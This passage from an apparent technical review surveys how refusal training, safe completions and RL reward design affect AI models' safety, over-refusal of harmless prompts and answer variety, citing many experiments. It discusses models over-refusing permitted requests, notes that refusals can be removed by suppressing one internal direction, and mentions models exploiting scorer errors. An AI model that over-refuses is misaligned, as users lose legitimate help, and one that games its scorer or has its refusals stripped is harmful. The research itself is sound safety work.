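A developer who wants explicit refusals could keep the refusal statement and vary its wording. Kim and Kim wrote 15 refusal phrases in different styles, some formal and some sympathetic, and put them in front of the same reasons. The table compares these phrases with the usual statements.

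| Model | XSTest answered: usual statements | 15 phrasings | Reasons only | AdvBench answered: usual statements | 15 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 55% | 71% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 63% | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 44% | 68% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 43% | 65% | 2% | 4% |

Varied phrasing helped three of the four models on XSTest, but none of them did as well as with reasons alone. It also made Mistral and Gemma less safe, an effect that doesn't appear in the results for Llama. Mistral complied with 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma answered no more of XSTest's questions despite being less safe.

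Varied phrasing doesn't solve the problem, perhaps partly because words in the prompt still become refusal triggers. To test this, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and left the rest with only reasons. When the word was "shoot", Llama's rate of answering harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The corresponding rates for "drug" and "steal" didn't change, and the rate for "kill" fell from 82% to 80%. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statements were attached to any of the other four words. With 50 test prompts per word, attaching the statements to "money" itself therefore accounts for only three more refusals.

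Repeated openings may also make refusals easier to remove by changing the network's internals. A network represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that the difference between refusing and complying often lies largely along a single direction in this space. Someone who can modify an open model can then disable most of its refusals by suppressing that direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked whether this concentration along one direction comes from the training data.

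The measure in that study is *stable rank*, which is 1 when a set of changes all lie along one line and grows as they spread over more directions. For the first tokens of the reference refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of references that begin with the most common first token).

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if 16 different first tokens are equally common. If half of the refusals begin with "I", it is 2, however varied the other half is, so adding a few unusual phrases to many standard ones changes it little.

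This formula describes the training targets, but how much of their variety reaches the network's internal state has to be measured. Labunets studied this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions it had initially answered, using refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each run ended when the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the changes inside the network spread over more directions, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer refusals.

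The training experiment used one small model and taught it to refuse harmless questions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary safety training. The attack also suppressed only one direction, and an attack that suppresses several might still succeed. Labunets doesn't expect varied openings to be a complete defence. Comparing the runs at the same refusal rate makes the comparison of attacks fair, but it hides any extra difficulty in learning to refuse. Mistral's results suggest that varied phrasing can add such difficulty, since it made the model's refusals less reliable on plain harmful requests.

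### Safety reasoning as a reference

*Reasoning models* work through a request in a written *reasoning trace* before they give a final answer. A reference for such a model can include a trace as well as an answer. Developers often get both from a stronger model and train a smaller model on them, a method called *distillation*.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of trace on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The first kind came directly from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, after a classifier removed traces and answers it judged unsafe. The table shows averages over the four models. Attack success covers 50 harmful questions, asked directly and under two kinds of attack. The reasoning score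 combines two mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Reference text for harmful prompts | Attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own safe responses | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's responses to an improved prompt | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
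| Template reasoning | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Empty trace and a stock refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's own responses improved safety surprisingly little, even though the classifier had labelled all of them safe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found five risky patterns in the reasoning traces. In some traces, the model never recognised that the request was harmful. In others, it seriously considered fulfilling the request, mentioned harmful details, or gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. The fifth pattern, *weak vacillation*, was harder to detect. The model rejects the harmful part of a request but hesitates over an innocent-looking part, such as a role the user wants it to play.

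Filtering raised the share of traces with weak vacillation from 33% to 66%, because it removed more of the other kinds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation brought no improvement. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered attack success from 45% to 21%. So a trace that is harmless in itself can still be a poor training example, because a model that imitates its hesitation may resolve it the wrong way on another prompt.

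Only 6.6% of the responses were free of all five patterns, so the researchers changed the instructions they gave DeepSeek-R1 instead of discarding the rest. The new instructions were to look for risks first, refuse at once if it found any, and begin the final answer with "Sorry". Attack success fell from 40.8% to 5.7%, while over-refusal rose from 1.9% to 7.5%.

GPT-4o wrote a set of short reasoning traces and a set that checked each request against eight fixed categories of harm, and both worked about as well as the long traces. All three sets follow roughly the same steps of analysing the request, comparing it with a policy and then responding. The long traces also included other readings of the user's intent, such as mere curiosity, but these rarely changed the verdict.

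That conclusion probably applies best to clear cases. The 50 harmful questions are plainly harmful, and most of XSTest's questions are plainly harmless once the reader understands the words. The request for a former partner's address is less clear, because a parent with legal papers and a stalker could write the same sentence. A test of such requests might show some benefit from considering more than one reading. The figures may also understate over-refusal, because the 100 harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the 150 in the test.

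The stock refusal gave the most erratic results. It left the attack success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model at 63.3%, but gave Qwen3-14B the lowest rate of any reference text, 1.3%. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, and the largest model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Researchers call such a loss of ability the *safety tax*. It probably occurred here because every safety reference contained an empty reasoning trace, which trained the model to skip its reasoning.

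A reasoning model's trace also puts the reasons before the refusal statement, which is the order that reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments. But the reasons apparently have to be in the training text. When Kim and Kim told their models, after training, to think step by step, the models trained on refusal statements still over-refused far more than those trained on reasons alone.

The smallest reference in this group is a single sentence. *SAFEPATH* (2025) trains a reasoning model to begin its trace with a short phrase about safety when the prompt is harmful, and leaves the rest of the trace and the answer untrained. It also uses a second set of examples to preserve ordinary reasoning. In the four-answer example, the loss has no term for R, E, H or U. The method depends on the model already tending to choose a safe answer once it has begun to think about safety. A training-free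 variant inserts the phrase when the model is in use.

A short opening phrase avoids most of the risk of over-anchoring, but it gives a model that reasons badly about safety very little to learn from. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on complete safe responses it has written itself, compared the two approaches on the same prompts. The average rate of harmful answers was 11.5% with the short phrase ("Let's think about safety first") and 4.5% with the full responses. The comparison isn't independent, because *ThinkSafe* proposes the full-response method, but the number of prompts can't explain the difference. The short phrase appears to be enough to prompt safe reasoning in many cases, but too little to teach it in the others.

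### Answers that help as far as they can

Most of the reference answers so far are refusals of some kind. The improved prompt for DeepSeek-R1 instructed it to refuse "without considering any alternative ways to fulfill" the request, which excludes H by design. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 using *safe completions*, where the goal is to give as much help as the company's safety policy allows.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its refusal training had made its response depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the danger of the answer. This is a particular weakness for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate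 or harmful purpose.

The training has two stages. For the SFT references, a reasoning model receives the request together with the written safety policy and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the trace and the answer, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, RL rewards each sampled answer with

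reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation.

Suppose the scorers rated R, E and H as fully safe, with helpfulness of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and gave U a safety score of 0. The rewards would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, so this reward separates three answers that a pure safety score would treat as equal. Multiplying the scores also creates a risk, because an answer with helpfulness of 1 and a borderline safety score of 0.5 would get 0.5, more than the fully safe E. The size of this risk depends on how severely the safety scorer treats minor violations.

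Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts averaged more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale itself accounts for part of this difference, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2.

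Human reviewers' judgments are better evidence. The reviewers compared 2,000 pairs of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy, and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers and 87% of the refusal model's as safe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. But on malicious prompts about illegal activity, the automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe than the refusal model, although the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

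The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These differences are larger than those between the two experimental models. But GPT-5 Thinking had a different architecture and different training data, and was more capable overall, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from safe completions.

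The controlled pair also does not show what the reference answers contributed, because OpenAI changed both the SFT references and the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe the change in the reward as the main one. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to give answers like H without becoming less safe overall, but weaker evidence that it could learn this by imitation alone.

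### More references or better ones

Adding more references of the same kind doesn't seem to help much with over-refusal. When Kim and Kim increased their safety data from 256 examples to 2,048, the models trained on reasons alone still over-refused less than the others. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues went from 100 examples to 1,000, attack success fell greatly but over-refusal rose slightly.

Better reference answers can achieve a lot with little data. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) began with about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates until 41,000 remained. DeepSeek-R1 answered each prompt with the relevant part of a written safety policy in its context. GPT-4o then scored the answers for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these to cover a wide range of harms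 and sources.

Fine-tuning on this set raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average share of safe responses on four tests from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its average reasoning score fell from 56.3% to 55.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 68.4% to 96.1% on safety and improved slightly on reasoning. Wang and colleagues credit the policy-based reasoning and the strict filter. However, their main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, and training only on harmful prompts, as they did, tends to cause it.

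Safety fine-tuning still needs harmless prompts even when the references are good. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%, even with carefully written traces, while attack success fell from 4.0–7.3% to 1.3–2.0%. The trade-off between harm and over-refusal therefore persists with better references, although they make it less severe.

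If each prompt had several references, such as R, E and H together, SFT could keep more than one safe answer likely. None of these experiments tested this. Kim and Kim's 15 phrasings varied the wording across the training set, but each prompt still had one correct answer. Writing several safe answers to every prompt would take more work, and the set would still be incomplete. SFT would still make a missing safe answer less likely, such as a suggestion to use a mediation service, whereas a reward like OpenAI's could favour that answer the first time the model produced it.

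## What happens when a model explores under a safety reward

RL only partly preserves the mix of short refusals (R), refusals with reasons (E) and safe partial help (H). A reward can favour safe answers that no reference contains, but the model learns most from the answers it already gives most often.

### One training step

GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, repeats one cycle many times. The model samples a group of rollouts for a prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages and updates the model. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the advantage of rollout i as

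Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where Rᵢ is its reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model samples ten answers to the request for a former partner's address, and they match its probabilities exactly, with four copies of R and two each of E, H and the unsafe answer (U). If a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each safe answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5, and each unsafe one gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2.

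The update then changes the score of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage. The four copies of R together get +2, E and H get +1 each, and U gets −4. Raising one answer also lowers all the others, as it does in SFT, but here these side effects cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every rollout earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

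GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above an upper limit, if its advantage is positive, or falls below a lower limit, if its advantage is negative. *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) sets these limits at 1.28 and 0.8.

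### Why the most common safe answer gains most

Real groups vary by chance, but the average push is easy to calculate. For an answer with probability p and reward r, it is

push = p × (r − average reward).

In the example, GRPO's pushes are these values multiplied by the number of rollouts, ten, and divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the probabilities after one push, then after many small pushes have reduced U to 1%.

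| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Push on its score | After one push | When U reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the short refusal | 0.4 | 1 | +0.08 | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| E, the refusal with reasons | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.204 | 0.15 |
| H, safe partial help | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.204 | 0.15 |
| U, the unsafe answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.167 | 0.01 |

Every safe answer becomes more likely at first, whereas SFT on R lowered E and H as strongly as U. But R gains twice as much as E or H because it is twice as common, and each step widens its lead. E and H rise to about 0.21, then fall as R's growing probability reduces theirs. They end up less likely than before training, even though every update raised their scores.

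Lochab and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under GRPO, the gap in probability between two correct answers tends to grow, and it grows faster the wider it already is. The reward doesn't counteract this, because a policy that gives only one correct answer scores as high as one that gives them all. They also trained a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. It settled on the output that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, it settled on one that happened to be sampled more often.

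Once an answer becomes much less probable than the others, it is unlikely to recover. At a probability of 1%, it appears in fewer than one in ten groups of ten rollouts, and the model can't learn from an answer it hasn't sampled.

These calculations treat answers as separate options, which probably exaggerates the effect for answers that share an opening, as R and E may. But the bias also occurs in real language models. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) measured how often GRPO raised the probability of correct solutions and found that it did so more often for solutions the model was already likely to produce. An extra reward for unlikely correct solutions reversed the pattern.

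Lochab and colleagues also change GRPO so that it trains the model to give every correct answer equal probability. This target is reasonable in mathematics but poor for safety if the scorer counts any harmless response as correct, because the model would then be trained to give blank responses and irrelevant remarks as much probability as H.

### What the scorer counts as good

Changing the reward can reverse the pushes. The table compares three rewards for the same policy. The last multiplies helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI's reward does, and uses the earlier illustrative values of 0.1 for R, 0.3 for E, 0.7 for H and 0 for U.

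| Answer | Any safe answer earns 1 | Only refusals earn 1 | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | +0.08 | +0.16 | −0.056 |
| E | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.012 |
| H | +0.04 | −0.12 | +0.092 |
| U | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.048 |

If only refusals earn a reward, the model learns to avoid H as strongly as U. In *WALKSAFE*, Pan, Tian and colleagues criticise existing safety RL for this reason, arguing that rewards for refusing encourage a model to reject an entire request when only part of it is risky.

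With the third reward, H gains most although R is twice as common. R is pushed down slightly more than U because it is common and its reward is below average. A sufficiently informative reward can therefore favor a better answer over one that starts out more common, provided the model samples the better answer often enough. But such a reward also requires the scorer to make more judgments, which creates more chances for error, and a model may learn to exploit those errors.

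### The pull of the reference policy

A KL penalty gives the model a reason to keep several safe answers. With π₀ as the reference policy, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over answers sampled from the current policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from π₀. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

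where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this step by step. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so R(y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

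Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities at this optimum. In the four-answer example, β = 1 gives 0.46 for R, 0.23 each for E and H, and 0.08 for U. With β = 0.1, U's probability falls to almost zero, and those of R, E and H rise proportionally, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

The same formula shows how much the result depends on the starting point. With a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, it multiplies the odds of a safe answer by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. If the reference policy answers a harmful prompt safely only 1% of the time, the optimal policy does so 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty, at β = 1, would preserve most of the model's unsafe behaviour.

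The 99.6% figure describes the best policy, which training may never reach. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the policy's KL distance from π*. But that distance covers every possible answer, while the model learns only from those it samples. If 1% of the model's answers are safe, a group of eight rollouts will contain a safe answer about 8% of the time. If most of those are short refusals and H has a probability of 0.01%, H will appear in roughly one group in 1,250. By then, training may already have made the refusals much more likely.

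A network may also be unable to represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training such a network with a small β tends to produce a policy that concentrates on a few valid answers, because that policy comes closest to a perfect reward. The prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't identify a safe value of β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. A developer therefore needs a penalty weak enough to let the model become safe but strong enough to preserve some variety, and such a penalty may not exist for a model that starts out very unsafe.

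### RL and SFT on the same prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares the safety of reasoning models trained by imitation (SFT) and by exploration (RL). The SFT data came from three public collections of safety reasoning, STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1. RL used the prompts from STAR-1 without its reference answers, and a general reward model scored the rollouts. The RL algorithm was REINFORCE++, which resembles GRPO in its clipping and normalised advantages and includes a KL penalty on each token.

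In the table, AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and a reward model rates the answers from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky prompts that the model being tested refuses. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, none added | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
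| The same, SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| The same, SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| The same, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| The same, RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, none added | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| The same, SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
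| The same, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| The same, RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

SFT results depended heavily on the data. SafeChain did not improve the DeepSeek model's safety and made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe, while STAR-1 made both safer. The effect of the same data also varied by model. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised that of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but the DeepSeek model overtook it.

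Jia and colleagues suspect that the origin of the references explains this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning traces, and the distilled DeepSeek model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. In support, they found that the distilled model assigned higher probabilities to the difficult tokens in STAR-1 than Granite did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two models that differ in many other ways.

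RL had the highest safety scores on both models in the table. It beat SFT on STAR-1 by 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ, and by 0.07 for both models on AIR-Bench. It also did better than SFT in seven of the eight reasoning comparisons, counting two further mathematics tests. The exception was Qwen3-8B's GPQA score, which fell slightly after RL and rose slightly after SFT. Jia and colleagues' claim that RL preserves reasoning is therefore broadly right, but RL's advantage over SFT on a good set of references is modest.

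The stronger argument for RL is that it did well without a carefully matched set of reference answers. It still needed a good reward model, so some of the work of choosing good examples shifted to building that model. RL also had existing refusals to build on, since the DeepSeek model refused 26% of AIR-Bench's prompts before training.

Jia and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap. All of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, so RL could have raised the AIR-Bench score by making the model refuse more of everything. The reasoning scores rule out a model that refuses mathematics problems, but they don't measure whether it refuses harmless questions that look dangerous.

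To examine how RL changed the model's reasoning, Jia and colleagues also had each version of the DeepSeek model follow the same traces and measured the entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning often changes direction. On harmful prompts, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after RL. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT and to 3.00 after RL. RL thus made the model more decisive about harmful prompts than SFT did, while narrowing its mathematical reasoning less. Jia and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because the model spends less effort considering unsafe directions.

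### Unsafe reasoning with a safe answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a model should be able to consider the harmful interpretation of an ambiguous request without acting on it, just as a model working on a mathematics problem can follow a mistaken idea, notice the error and recover. When they gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning traces rarely became harmful, but when one did, the answer tended to become harmful too.

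The SEAR method rewards the reasoning trace and the final answer separately. On harmful prompts, the trace gets a higher reward for being more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, while the answer gets a higher reward for being safe. On harmless prompts, the reward is for helpfulness. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned safety reasoning by imitation, and used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

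Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole rollout. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. They then excluded rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together and the remaining updates favoured both.

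The version that worked calculated separate advantages for the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens. A rollout with harmful reasoning and a safe answer could then earn credit for both parts, without the reward for one affecting the other. The researchers averaged the parameters from four training runs to produce the final model, and did the same for their RL baselines.

They measured safety under two automated attacks and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, then combined the two rates into one score from 0 to 1.

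| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| RL with both rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| Kim and colleagues' earlier model, 7B | 0.909 |
| RL with a reward for the answer alone, 1.5B | 0.892 |

SEAR had the best combined score despite being much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model. That score is a quadratic mean, the square root of (safety² + compliance²)/2, which is a strange choice for measuring a trade-off because it favours unequal results. A model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 scores slightly higher than one with 0.9 on both, and a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. The two separate rates, which Kim and Kumar also plot, are more informative.

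Another attack targeted the reasoning trace. On one set of harmful prompts, the average safety of the answers was 0.901 for SEAR, 0.894 with the rewards added together, 0.869 with only the answer reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary open model. On a second set, the figures were 0.815, 0.798, 0.769 and 0.677, in the same order. Rewarding harmful reasoning appears to help a model recover from it, although most of SEAR's lead over Qwen3 was already present with the answer reward alone.

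Imitation taught this behaviour less effectively than RL. Kim and Kumar had other models write traces that began harmfully and then turned to a safe answer, and used them for SFT with the same prompts and starting model. The resulting model scored lower than SEAR and was weaker against attacks. They describe it as both compliant and prone to over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile, so the comparison supports RL but doesn't fully explain why SFT did worse. One plausible explanation is that SFT trains the model to recover only from reasoning written by another model, while RL trains it to recover from its own.

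The reasoning can itself do harm. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the trace works through a plan for blackmail before the model refuses, so a user who can read the trace sees the plan anyway. In the example of the former partner's address, a trace could contain most of U and still earn full marks because the final answer was H. The cap limits how much reward harmful reasoning can earn, but it doesn't remove the incentive to produce it. Kim and Kumar say they care primarily about the final answer, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that the reasoning could be harmful.

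Jia and colleagues scored the distilled DeepSeek model's whole response, including the trace, as markedly less safe than the final answer alone, which makes the objection more serious. A developer could hide the traces from users, but not once the model's parameters are public. SEAR therefore seems reasonable as a research method for reducing over-refusal, but risky for an open model.

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other about whether models should explore unsafe ideas. Jia and colleagues tested safety on harmful prompts, where thinking longer about the request may help little. Kim and Kumar also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where the model has to distinguish between a harmful and a harmless interpretation. Testing Jia and colleagues' RL models on XSTest would help settle the question. If those models answered its safe questions as well as SEAR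 does, there would be little reason to encourage harmful reasoning.

### Variety after training

A model can try many answers during training and still settle on one by the end. The variety of its rollouts affects what training can discover, but how much its answers vary for users depends on the entropy of the finished policy.

Researchers were studying this loss of variety before GRPO. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues examined the effects of RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences usually supplies the reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, cites their work on how RLHF models struggle to give diverse responses. Jia and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that RL generalises better than SFT, so this better generalisation may come with less varied answers.

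Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They counted how often a model solved a problem on one attempt and how often it solved it at least once in 32. The second measure rewards variety, since 32 copies of the same wrong solution are no better than one.

| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six mathematics tests | One attempt | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23.6% | 57.1% |
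| After GRPO | 37.6% | 54.7% |
| After Li and colleagues' version of GRPO | 43.3% | 68.5% |

GRPO made the model much more reliable on a single attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. That share barely changed for the 32-billion-parameter version, though, going from 62.9% to 63.1%.

Li and colleagues' version lowers the advantage of answers the model is already confident about and raises that of less likely ones. With the strength of this adjustment set to 0.3, their preferred value, it produced the results in the table. At 1.0, the two rates fell to 39.0% and 56.2%, only a little above ordinary GRPO. A developer can therefore preserve more variety during RL, but a large adjustment starts to work against the reward. These tests also don't show whether the method would work for safety, where an unlikely answer that the scorer wrongly rewards could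 do real damage.

Another approach is to recover variety after training. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) started with three models already trained to follow instructions. One of these, Qwen3-4B, produced nearly the same ghostly child every time they asked it for a game monster. For each model, they sampled answers from both the trained version and its base model, and had the trained version rewrite the base model's answers in the trained version's style. After removing unsafe and poor answers, they paired answers of similar quality and used DPO to favour the one in each pair that differed more from the rest.

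The table gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which repeatedly samples answers to the same open-ended prompts, and the attack success rate on HarmBench's direct requests.

| Model | Distinct answers: base | Trained | Recovered | Attack success: base | Trained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 41.3% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 | 55.4% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
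| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

All three models regained more than half of the variety they had lost. The small drops in attack success are within the margins of error, so the method caused no detectable loss of safety on these direct requests. It did reduce Llama's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 68.4%.

The original loss of variety can't be attributed to RL alone, because it occurred over all of each model's training after the base stage. Recovering that variety also depends on selecting the new answers carefully. On another set of prompts, Samuel and colleagues compared their method with DDPO, which gives more weight to diverse preferred answers. DDPO produced more distinct answers from Qwen3-4B than their method did (6.83 against 5.88), but attack success rose to 29.6%, compared with 7.5% for theirs.

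Samuel and colleagues trained their models on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, so the models' answers became more varied on requests where almost any sensible answer is acceptable. On harmful prompts, new unsafe answers would also count as variety. A useful test would sample many answers to each harmful prompt, discard the unsafe and empty ones, and count the different kinds of help that remain.

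## How exploration goes wrong without a reference

RL can only reinforce answers the model samples, and it ranks them by what the scorer measures. Without a reference answer, either limit can keep a model unsafe. The model may never sample a safe answer to some prompts, and on others it may score well in ways its developers didn't intend. The damage depends partly on how safe the model was before RL.

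### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns about safety only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to a safe answer and 0 to an unsafe one, and the model answers a prompt safely with probability p. If the G rollouts in a group are independent, all of them are safe with probability p^G, and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G. Chen and colleagues subtract both from 1 to get the chance of a mixed group:

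P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Probability of a safe answer | Mixed group, 8 rollouts | Mixed group, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

When all eight answers in a group are safe, or all eight are unsafe, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. This does little harm when the answers are all safe, but the prompts that produce only unsafe answers are the ones where the model most needs correcting.

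When a safe answer does turn up, training reinforces it strongly. If one answer in eight is safe, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the safe answer has an advantage of +2.6 and each unsafe one has −0.4. Larger groups are more likely to include a safe answer, but generating 64 rollouts takes eight times as much compute as generating eight, and even 64 rarely include a safe answer when p is 0.001.

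A scorer with finer grades would prevent exact ties but could create a different problem. Suppose all eight answers are unsafe, and the scorer gives seven of them 0.02 and the other 0.03. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer that scored 0.03 gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a safe answer would get in the previous example. Chen and colleagues also point out that unsafe answers can earn positive advantages this way, because GRPO only compares answers with others in the group.

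Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models on harmful prompts with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, and measured how often all the answers in a group received the same reward. Half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers. If every prompt had the same probability p of a safe answer, p would be about 8%. They expect p to vary widely across prompts instead, because earlier training makes a reasoning model consistent. Its reasoning may change from one rollout to the next, but they expect it to refuse some harmful prompts nearly every time and comply with others nearly every time.

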